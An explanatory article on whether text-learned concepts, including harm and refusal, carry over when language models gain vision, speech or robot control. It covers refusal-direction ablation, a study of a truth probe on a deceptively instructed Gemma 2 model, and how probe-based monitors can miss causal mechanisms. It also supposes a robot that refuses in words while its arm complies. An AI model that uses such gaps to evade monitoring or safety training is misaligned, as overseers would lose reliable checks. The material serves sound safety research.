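# Do concepts learned from text transfer intact when models gain vision, hearing or action?

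## How a text model is extended to images, sound and robot control

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Many AI systems that describe photographs, answer spoken questions or move robot arms are built around such a model. Their developers take a model already trained on text and add parts that let it handle another modality, meaning another kind of input or output. By then the text model has acquired concepts. A concept is whatever inside a model lets it treat different inputs as cases of the same thing. For example, a model may treat "koala" and "sparrow" as animals, or two differently worded requests for a poison recipe as harmful. Training a text model to refuse dangerous requests, or to give weight to moral considerations, relies on such concepts.

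After the extension, the model can receive a photograph of a koala instead of the word. How the developers joined the parts, and which parts they kept training, strongly affects whether the model's concept of an animal responds to the photograph and whether its concept of a harmful request responds to a spoken one.

### Tokens, layers and directions

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. For Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the list has 200,064 entries, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). The model replaces each token with a vector, here an ordered list of 3,072 numbers, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using information from the tokens before it, and a further step then transforms each vector separately. Each layer outputs a new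 vector of 3,072 numbers per token. These numbers are the model's activations, and the vector that a model computes for an input at a given layer is its representation of that input. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every token on the list. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A model computes new activations for each input. Its weights (or parameters) are the stored numbers that determine what each layer does, and only training changes them. Phi-4-Mini has 3.8 billion weights.

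A list of 3,072 numbers also gives the position of a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a concept can correspond to a direction in that space. Suppose someone runs many sentences about animals through a model, averages the activations at one layer, and does the same for sentences about tools. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

r = (μ_animals − μ_tools) / ‖μ_animals − μ_tools‖

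Here μ is an average, and the division sets the length of r to 1. The distance a new input's activation extends along r measures how much more animal-like than tool-like its representation is. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) compute a refusal direction the same way from harmful and harmless requests. A direction computed this way reflects whatever differs between the two sets of examples, including phrasing. Some concepts may not be represented by a single direction.

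### From a photograph to an answer

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) built one simple enough to follow from end to end. An example input is a photo of a koala with the question "Is there a koala in this image?"

The photo goes first to an encoder, a network that turns an image into vectors. Xu and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, without captions or class labels. It divides the photo into small patches and outputs one vector per patch. These vectors have the wrong length for the language model and follow the encoder's own conventions, so a small network called the projector converts each one into a vector of the length the language model uses for tokens. The language model, or language backbone, is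 a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. It receives the converted patch vectors followed by the tokens of the question, and answers "yes" or "no". During training, Xu and colleagues measured the error on that answer and adjusted only the projector.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the same arrangement as an equation. For an image x, a question q and an answer a,

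p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where E is the encoder, P the projector, emb(q) the question's token vectors and f the backbone. The semicolon means only that one list of vectors follows the other. Larger systems add refinements. Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, compresses each two-by-two block of patch features into a single vector, and it also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the backbone, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains.

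The backbone processes the patch vectors as if they were tokens, but they do not resemble the vector for any word. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector inside GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 743 billion parameters, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was 0.02 at the entrance to the backbone, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77, close to the end. A concept that text and images share is therefore more likely to appear some way into the backbone than at its entrance. The averages cannot show more than that, because the vector for an image of a koala could move into the region of text vectors and still be closer to "wallaby" than to "koala".

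### Speech and movement

Speech is added in the same way. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the version of Phi-4-Mini that accepts images and audio, an audio encoder produces one vector of 1,024 numbers for every 80 milliseconds of sound, and a projector turns each vector into the 3,072 numbers that the backbone takes as input. A minute of speech therefore takes up 750 tokens. DeSTA2.5, one of the speech models that Foo and Lee examine, also gives the backbone a written transcript, so text concepts that seem to respond to sound may be responding to the transcript instead.

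Robot control also changes the model's output. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, an instruction such as "pick up the red block" and often the current positions of the robot's joints, and produces movement commands. Developers usually start from a vision-language model and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

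One way to control a robot with a language model is to represent movements as tokens. Developers divide each quantity, such as the sideways shift of the gripper, into a limited number of steps and give each step its own token. The model then generates movements as it would generate words. Google's RT-2 (2023), the open model OpenVLA (2024) and SpatialVLA (2025) all work this way. However, generating one token at a time is slow, and a robot arm may need many commands per second.

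The alternative is a separate action network that takes the backbone's activations as input and outputs movements as continuous numbers. It may calculate them in a single pass. More elaborate versions use flow matching, in which the network starts from random numbers and refines them over several small steps into a plausible movement. π0.5 (2025), from the American company Physical Intelligence, uses this design, with an action network of 311.5 million parameters according to *MambaAct* (2026). *VLAFlow* (2026) joins a four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to an action network that produces 16 movement steps at a time. The backbone typically processes the scene once, and the action network reuses the stored result at each refinement step. The system described in *AdaVLA* (2026) has ten such steps.

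The action network takes its input from the backbone's internal layers, so the backbone does not have to finish a sentence or work out a full answer first. In π0.5 and the smaller SmolVLA, each layer of the action network reads from the backbone layer just before the corresponding depth, according to *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026). A text model normally declines a request by writing that it will not help, but an action network that outputs only joint movements has no equivalent way to decline unless it is trained to have one.

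### Which weights training can change

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarises the usual recipe, which starts with a separately trained encoder and language model. Developers first train the projector while keeping the other two frozen, so their weights do not change. Then they train all three together on questions and instructions. Projects differ mostly in how far they take the second step.

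Some systems leave the language model's parameters unchanged. Lee and colleagues froze all 743 billion parameters of GLM-5.2 and trained only a projector with 50 million parameters, about 0.007% of the total. On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems with pictures, the system answered 56.8% of the questions correctly with the pictures and 42.3% without them. Given only text, a frozen language model behaves exactly as it did before the projector was added.

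A frozen backbone may behave differently when it is given an image. Lee and colleagues trained their projectors on examples that gave answers without written reasoning, and the frozen backbone then tended to omit it too. The Qwen3 model with four billion parameters wrote out reasoning in only 19% of its MMMU-Pro answers, although the prompt had switched reasoning on. The 14-billion version did so in 81%. Reinforcement learning, again on the projector alone, largely restored the written reasoning. A projector can evidently affect a backbone much as a prompt does. Lee and colleagues conclude that any safety guarantee trained into the projector is weak, because a stronger prompt can override the behaviour it introduces.

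A backbone can also be lightly tuned, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices beside them. *AuRA* (2026) adds LoRA only to the early layers and trains them to do the work of a speech encoder, so the finished system does not need one. Phi-4-Multimodal has one set of LoRA matrices for vision, with 370 million parameters, and another for speech, with 460 million. When the input is only text, it uses the original language model. When the input includes an image, the added matrices also affect how the backbone processes the question, so a text-only safety test examines a somewhat different network from the one that processes images.

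Qwen3-VL is fully tuned. Its developers trained the projector on 67 billion tokens, then trained every parameter on about 2.1 trillion more. They included plain text to protect the model's language skills, and they report that the largest version beats its text-only counterpart on most language benchmarks. Smaller projects with less text in their training mix can fare worse. *Mellow* (2025) compares two versions of a small audio model. The fully tuned version did better on most audio tasks but, unlike the LoRA version, could no longer answer "What is the color of the sky?" Such a loss is called forgetting. Good benchmark scores are evidence against it, but they don't rule it out for concepts the benchmarks don't test.

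All these models were adapted from a finished text model. A natively multimodal model learns from text and other modalities together from early on, so it has no earlier text-only concepts to preserve or lose. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes experimental models of this kind, trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion of mixed material, with a single layer in place of the encoder. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family is a released example. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes frozen encoders for most sizes, but the 12-billion-parameter model has no encoder. It takes in raw image squares of 48 by 48 pixels and 40-millisecond pieces of raw sound, each through little more than one matrix multiplication.

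*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that this Gemma model has no separate image encoder, but its early and middle layers behave like one. The output depends strongly on the activations at image positions up to layer 22, near the middle of the network. A natively multimodal model may thus still process images separately in some layers before connecting them to the concepts it uses for text.

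Developers also use the word "native" loosely. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) applies it to a model that continues from Kimi K2, which had already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, with another 15 trillion of mixed text and images. By the definition above, that is an adapted model with unusually long additional training. The team's comparison favours starting early. With the total amount of training fixed, a model trained on images from the beginning scored 45.5 on text knowledge and 43.8 on visual reasoning, while one trained on them only in the last fifth scored 43.1 and 39.0. But the early model also had a smaller share of images in its mix (10% against 50%), so timing alone may not explain the gap. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter successor that Kimi (2026) announced in July, is also labelled native.

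### Probes, steering and ablation

When a model correctly answers a question about a koala, it could be using the concept it learned from text or a new one it learned from pictures. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they work directly with the model's activations, using three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. Lee and colleagues trained one on their projector's output to tell patches of an object from patches of background, and it scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can show that information is easy to read from activations, but not that the model uses it.

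In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations while it runs and check whether its behaviour changes. An activation x becomes x + k·r, where r is the direction and k sets the strength. Steering can show that adding r is enough to produce a behaviour, but it cannot show that the model relies on r without the intervention.

Ablation removes the direction r from an activation x by replacing x with x − (x·r)r, which leaves the rest of x unchanged. Researchers may then rescale the result to the original length of x. Single neurons can be ablated in a similar way. Ablation can show that a behaviour depends on a component at a particular place in the model, but if the behaviour doesn't change, that doesn't show the concept is unused, because other layers or directions may also carry it.

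The tools can give different results for the same layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes speech, Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless spoken requests almost perfectly at every backbone layer they tested, including layer 8. The harmless requests came from templates, which probably made this easier. They then measured how removing the direction changed the model's lean towards refusal, a score that averaged 6.85 beforehand. The score fell by 0.10 when they removed the direction at layer 8, and by 7.10 at layer 16. Removing the directions of layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01, which might mean that later layers compensate when only one early layer loses its direction. But layer 15 has a large effect alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the earlier layers contribute.

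## What it would mean for a concept to transfer intact

Foo and Lee could detect the concept of harm at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing its direction there had little effect. Whether the concept was intact at that layer depends on what "intact" means, and the word can mean at least five things. Suppose a model learned the concept "koala" from text and now receives a photograph of a koala.

- The concept keeps its *arrangement* if photographs stand in the same pattern of relations as words do, with koalas closer to wallabies than to hammers.
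- It is *readable* if a probe can tell from the activations that the photograph shows a koala.
- It keeps its *feature* if the direction, neurons or other components that do the work for the word also do it for the photograph.
- It keeps its *knowledge* if what the model learned about koalas from text, such as that they eat eucalyptus leaves, is available when it receives the photograph.
- It has *control* if it determines what the model does with the photograph, for example which answer it gives or whether it refuses.

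Safety training is meant to secure control. Much of the research on transfer measures arrangement or readability instead, because these are easier to measure.

### Arrangement without control, and control without arrangement

To compare arrangements, researchers list how similar each item is to every other item in one set of activations, make the same list for another set, and check how well the lists agree. Perfect agreement still leaves control open. Take the refusal direction r, with length 1, and suppose that a model refuses whenever x·r is positive for an activation x. Now suppose that images reach that layer in mirror image:

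x′ = x − 2(x·r)r

The reflection turns x·r into −x·r and leaves the rest of x unchanged. The distance between any two images stays the same, so their arrangement is fully preserved. But the model would now answer the harmful requests and refuse the harmless ones. A real projector is unlikely to do precisely this, but the example shows that the relations among representations don't determine which representations lead to which responses.

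*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general case for a small network with two layers of weights, y = W₂W₁x, where the activations between the layers are h = W₁x. Changing W₂ alone gives the network a different function but leaves h the same. It is also possible to change h without changing the function. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes h to Qh but leaves every output the same, because the two Qs cancel. If Q stretches one dimension a thousandfold, items whose activations were close together can end up far apart. Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the activations of a set of items, plotted as points, drew an elephant, while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits, and it kept its predicted labels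 for the whole training set.

They built these networks on purpose, though. They also proved that a two-layer network must have an arrangement that follows the task if it tolerates small random changes to its weights as well as possible. Ordinary training may favour such networks, so similar arrangements could be common in practice without being required.

In an adapted model, the projector can do the conversion. According to *Lost in Embeddings* (2025), the projectors of existing vision-language models change 40–60% of the nearest-neighbour rankings among images. These projectors therefore alter the encoder's arrangement of images, yet the models can still answer questions about pictures. But if the encoder gives two kinds of image the same vector, no projector can separate them.

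A language model can use image vectors that lie outside the region its text vectors occupy. Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, trained small mapping networks for images, video and sound and attached them to frozen language models. Inside Vicuna, a model with seven billion parameters, the vectors for text and for the other modalities stayed in separate narrow regions, yet the system could caption images and answer questions about them. This finding concerns only location, because two groups of vectors can lie far apart and still have the same internal arrangement. They also found that systems whose image and text vectors were more similar tended to perform better and to describe fewer objects that weren't there.

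Theory gives some reason to expect a link between representational and functional similarity. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives an upper limit on the error from joining parts of two models with a learned map, and the limit depends on how similar the models' arrangements are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but only under a strict definition that requires the representations to preserve everything about the input. The guarantee also covers only what could be extracted from the representations, which may differ from what an existing network does extract. For the measures in common use, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) concludes that one generally cannot expect representational and functional scores to correlate.

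Philosophers reached a related conclusion about minds. If a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog, a record of what causes the state can't settle whether it stands for dogs or for dogs and badly lit horses, so something else must. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that large models converge on one arrangement because they all model the same reality. They argue that matching arrangements don't fix what a state represents, which depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

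### Readable but unused

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave each word a random label, the same one every time the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict those labels too. A probe that can memorise random labels deserves less credit for predicting real ones, so they subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real labels.

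The check covers only the probe's own abilities. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can accurately read properties the model doesn't need for its task, as *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts. The same year, Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered. One possible reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

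Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch in both directions between what a probe can read from a small vision model and what affects the model's answer. They trained the 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100% accuracy. It has a vector for each image patch and an extra vector that collects information for the final count. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. One image contained a square and a rectangle, and another only the square. Copying the square's middle-layer activation from the first run into the second changed the answer from one to two, although the square was the same in both images. Yet a probe could read the total count only poorly from the object patches at those layers. In the final layers the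 probe was right more than 90% of the time, but copying the patches no longer changed the answer, so someone who relied on the probe would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layers.

Language models can also give a wrong answer even when the right one can be read from their internal activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model chose wrongly, a probe on its last layer picked the correct answer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

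The example most relevant to safety is about truthfulness. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a published probe that reads whether statements are true, in a version of Google's Gemma 2 instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, here of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how strongly the probe weights them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top directions in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing directions that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of directions that only the probe weighted strongly flipped 6%, and removing the same number at random flipped 1%.

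When Tiwari and colleagues made the rankings on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The flips also did not make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way. This is one model on one yes-or-no task, but it is a warning for anyone who wants to monitor a model with a probe, because the probe can be accurate and still depend mostly on directions that have little effect on the answer.

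### The same feature, and the knowledge attached to it

Two inputs can lead to the same behaviour through different parts of a model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a text version and an image version. In one task, the models had to recall a fact about a person or landmark, given either the name or a picture. For each version, the researchers looked for the circuit, the smallest set of attention components and neurons that could reproduce over 80% of the model's performance with the rest disabled. On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components.

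Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. The components that process the question and those that produce the answer were largely interchangeable, even though only 12% of the question components were the same. The components that process the picture or the text passage were not interchangeable. A model can therefore have the knowledge and give the right answer without using the same feature for pictures and text. This matters for safety because training a model on text to refuse may not affect components used only for images.

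Shukor and Cord appear to have found the opposite, that text and images activate largely the same weights. For two datasets, one of questions about images and one of plain captions, the overlap was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they counted the most active 50% or 70% of weights, and two random selections of that size would overlap by 0.33 or 0.54. Nikankin and colleagues subtracted chance overlap, and their circuits contained only 7% of components for text and 15% for images. Both results can be correct, because how much of a feature two modalities share depends heavily on how narrowly one defines the feature.

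The same feature may also respond to an image without the model retrieving what it learned about the concept from text. Nikankin and colleagues found that representations of images resemble those of matching text only in the later layers. If a model uses earlier layers to look up what koalas eat, it could recognise a koala in a photograph too late to retrieve that fact. Even when a model can retrieve the relevant knowledge, it may not use it to guide its behaviour. For example, it might correctly answer that the liquid in a photograph is poisonous but still include it when asked for a drink recipe.

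### A cube known by touch

In 1688 the Dublin lawyer William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke to imagine someone born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person gained sight, could they say which was which by looking, before touching them? Locke thought not. *Many Molyneux Questions* explains that Locke took the issue to be whether we have one idea of a sphere for both senses or a separate idea for each.

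In the terms used here, Locke took Molyneux's question to be about the feature. Read literally, the question is about control, because the newly sighted person has to give the right answer. An experiment can check readability separately by testing whether the person can tell the sphere from the cube by sight alone. Knowledge would include the fact that a sphere rolls and a cube doesn't, and arrangement would mean that shapes that feel alike also look alike.

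Held and colleagues tried the experiment in 2011 with five patients aged 8 to 17 from a programme that treats curable blindness in India. All five had been blind from birth, four with cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, each patient felt or saw a shape made of toy blocks and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers later retested three of them with new shapes, one after only five days. Without any training in between, their score had risen to about 80%, as Cheng (2015) reports in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*.

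Held and colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no. On their reading, the patients could tell the shapes apart by sight but did not at first use what they knew by touch to choose between them. The patients then learned the connection within days through ordinary experience.

The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that matching one seen shape to another may require only crude cues, such as shadows and rough outlines. If so, the patients may not yet have seen the shapes properly, and the experiment did not test what Molyneux asked. Schwenkler suggested letting the objects or the patients move, or using simpler or flat shapes. Cheng replies that flat shapes shift the difficulty to touch, since many blind children misread even simple raised-line drawings. Success would also be hard to interpret. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* notes that, on the standard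 reading, the person must recognise the shape without inferring the answer, and a clever patient could reason that the thing with corners must be the cube.

Later cases are more favourable to a link that exists before experience. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* cites a report by Chen and colleagues (2016) of one child who could match touch to sight within three days of surgery. In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) tested two boys born blind in both eyes, four and five days after their operations. Each was right in nine trials out of ten, although neither could use both eyes together to perceive depth. Maimon and colleagues think this speed suggests that surgery uncovers existing connections. But Held's patients also improved within days, so the timing is equally consistent with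 learning from experience. A third boy, who had always had one good eye, was right in only six trials out of ten, which suggests that ten trials are too few to settle much.

In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) ruled out earlier visual experience by hatching chicks in darkness. They kept the chicks there for at least 24 hours with either smooth or bumpy cubes. In their first minutes of light, chicks that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near a smooth cube, compared with 45% for chicks that had lived with bumpy ones. These are averages over 72 chicks (another 31 approached neither cube), and the result concerns texture, not shape. It is still good evidence that, in one species, some link between touch and sight does not depend on having seen and touched things together.

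An adapted model differs from Molyneux's blind person because its projector has usually been trained on images paired with text, which is the joint experience that Molyneux excluded. If the model recognises a cube, it may have learned to connect images of cubes with the word during that training. A fair version of the test would leave cubes out of the paired examples and then show the model a cube.

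### The argument that learned values survive

With these distinctions, we can spell out the case for expecting a text model's values to hold when it gains a new modality. The case has five premises.

1. Training on text gave the model an adequate concept of harm.
2. When something harmful arrives as a picture, as speech or through a robot's camera, the input reaches that concept.
3. The training that added the new modality left the concept usable.
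4. Once active, the concept triggers the response that the model learned from text, such as refusing.
5. That response governs the new outputs, including a robot's movements.

The argument needs all five to hold. If each held in 95% of the cases where the ones before it held, all five would hold in only about 77% of cases.

Researchers can test whether the concept of harm is adequate without using any pictures. They would describe a dangerous scene completely in words and ask the original text model about it. If the model misses the danger, the fault lies in what it learned from text. Judgments that followed wording rather than harm, such as a refusal to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, would also suggest that the concept is inadequate.

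To test whether speech and pictures activate a concept learned from text, such as harmfulness, researchers need the same requests in typed, spoken and pictured form. They should train a probe on the typed requests and apply it unchanged to the others, because a probe trained on pictures might find a separate concept. If the model can describe a harmful picture correctly while the concept it uses for harmful text stays inactive, the concept has not transferred intact. Pictures of written words are a poor test, because success may only show that the model can read.

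If further training had damaged the concept, the original and adapted models would respond differently to identical typed requests. Fewer refusals from the adapted model would be a reason to suspect damage but would not show what had gone wrong. If steering the adapted model with the original refusal direction still makes it refuse, the refusal response has survived and the model has probably become worse at recognising harm.

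If a model said that a picture shows something dangerous and then helped anyway, that would refute the premise that the concept of harm triggers refusal. Inside the model, the concept would be active while activations along the refusal direction stayed low.

A robot that writes a refusal while its arm carries out the request would be evidence against the last premise. Researchers could also test the premise by steering the backbone towards refusal and checking whether the robot's movements change. Some robot models encode an instruction without following it, so this premise needs its own test even when the others hold.

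Evidence against any one premise would defeat the argument. Its conclusion could still be true, because a developer can train a model directly to refuse harmful pictures, speech or movements. Good behaviour after such training would not be evidence that the values learned from text had transferred.

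## Whether text and vision models arrange concepts alike

A vision encoder and a language model may already arrange the same things in the same pattern before developers join them. If they do, a concept learned from text has a good chance of responding to pictures. Otherwise, the projector has to learn the connection from paired examples, and may learn it only for the kinds of things those examples show. Researchers have therefore compared vision models and language models that had not been joined.

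### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either should come to represent the reality behind them.

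"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect large text and vision models to arrange concepts alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on varied tasks narrows the options. Larger models can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which limits how differently two large models will solve the same problem.

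They also worked through an idealised case. Suppose the world consists of separate events, and a photograph or a sentence is enough to identify exactly which event took place. Each model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. The best solution gives two observations a and b the similarity

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. The fraction is how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. That depends only on the events, so a model of photographs and a model of sentences would arrive at the same similarities. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared colours. They worked out one arrangement from how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs and another from language models' vectors for colour words. The two were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

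Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is weak where it assumes a photograph and a sentence carry the same information. It is hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one.

For their main test, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of models, they compared the layers and kept the highest similarity score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the score reached only 0.16, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They left open whether this meant strong similarity obscured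 by noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain.

### Counting shared neighbours

The score they used is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i in a collection of n, find the k images closest to its image, N_img(i), and the k captions closest to its caption, N_txt(i). Then count how many items the two lists share, divide by k, and average over the collection:

score = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_img(i) ∩ N_txt(i)| / k

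Here is an invented example with five items and k = 2.

| Item | Two closest images | Two closest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| koala | wallaby, sparrow | wallaby, boomerang | 0.5 |
| wallaby | koala, sparrow | koala, boomerang | 0.5 |
| sparrow | koala, wallaby | koala, wallaby | 1 |
| hammer | boomerang, sparrow | boomerang, wallaby | 0.5 |
| boomerang | hammer, sparrow | koala, wallaby | 0 |

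A boomerang looks more like a hammer than a marsupial, but texts about Australia mention it together with koalas and wallabies. The last column averages 0.5, which is exactly what chance would produce. If the lists were random, the probability that a neighbour on one list is also on the other would be k/(n − 1), which here is 2/4. With 1,024 items and k = 10, chance gives just under 0.01, so 0.16 is about 16 times as high.

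The score ignores the order of the neighbours on a list and any item that isn't on the list. Huh and colleagues chose this deliberately. They had first tried CKA, which compares the complete tables of similarities between items, and found only a weak trend. They argued that it may not matter precisely how similar a model makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Allowing for chance

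Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons larger models can score higher without being more similar. First, their vectors have more dimensions. Two sets of unrelated random vectors get a CKA score above zero, and that score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. The neighbour score is much less sensitive to this, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n). Second, deeper models have more layers to compare, and taking the best of many comparisons raises the result even when every comparison is noise.

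Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that images no longer go with their own captions, and then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, a raw score s becomes

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything within the usual range of chance scores 0.

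Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-caption pairs from the same Wikipedia dataset. The correlation between the language model's ability and the CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They also found that the models matched on which items were neighbours but not on the distances between them. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are near each other.

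### Larger collections

An item's nearest neighbours depend on what else is in the collection. If it contains only a few cars, the nearest neighbours of a car will be those cars, in both modalities, because nothing closer is available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore used a much larger collection to compare DINOv2 with a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. With k = 10, the score was 0.135 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and 0.008 when the neighbours could come from 15 million pairs. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when they kept k at one hundredth of the collection's size, the score hardly changed as the collection grew.

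With 1,024 items, ten neighbours are about 1% of the collection, so two models can do fairly well on that test by placing vehicles with vehicles and birds with birds. With 15 million items, ten neighbours are less than one in a million, and the models have to match on much finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues give the example of a car. In a large collection, the closest image may show a car in the same pose, while the closest caption may describe the same model of car in any pose, so the two sensible neighbours are different items. They conclude from this evidence that vision and language models share coarse categories but not the fine structure within them. They also argue that the "local" similarity that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is of this coarse kind, since that test also used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

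Koepke and colleagues also compared models within one modality, to check whether a larger collection makes the test harder for any two models. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every collection size, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores within one modality fell by half at most, while the score between images and text fell to about a fiftieth of its initial value. The pattern was the same when they chose the best layers afresh at each size and when they used other models. Detailed new captions for a million images, averaging 478 words each, raised the scores, but they still fell as the collection grew.

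A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so the arrangements do match to some degree within the broadest categories. Koepke and colleagues reply that beating chance by a wide margin is not enough, because two identical arrangements would match at every level of detail. That is a good objection to the claim that the models are converging on one representation, but it matters less if the question is only whether they share some structure that a projector can use.

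They looked at the levels separately with ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and captions of about 500 words. This time they correlated the full lists of distances between items. When they kept only the three strongest directions in each model's vectors, the correlation between the image and text lists was about 0.75. Including all directions lowered it to 0.55. The same change lowered the correlation between two vision models, or two language models, by no more than 0.02. The weaker directions therefore contain structure that models of one modality share and models of the other arrange differently.

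Some of the ImageNet figures fit the conclusion less well. Within single classes, the correlation between images and text was 77–85% of the correlation between two vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, the match within classes is not clearly worse than the match between them. The detailed captions for each photograph may have improved the match. The evidence is therefore stronger for a gap that is hard to close than for a complete absence of shared fine structure.

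### Why the details differ

Part of the gap may come from how the models learn. DINOv2 trains on different crops of one photograph, which share the same viewpoint and lighting. A language model learns to continue a document, and the continuation has the same style and wording as the text before it. This training encourages each model to keep details that have no counterpart in the other modality, such as the car's pose.

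Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, develop this into a theorem. The theorem covers models that learn to give similar vectors to two observations of the same scene, such as two captions that different people wrote for one photograph. In an idealised world, models trained this way on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if they share no data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports approximate agreement of this kind between language and vision models.

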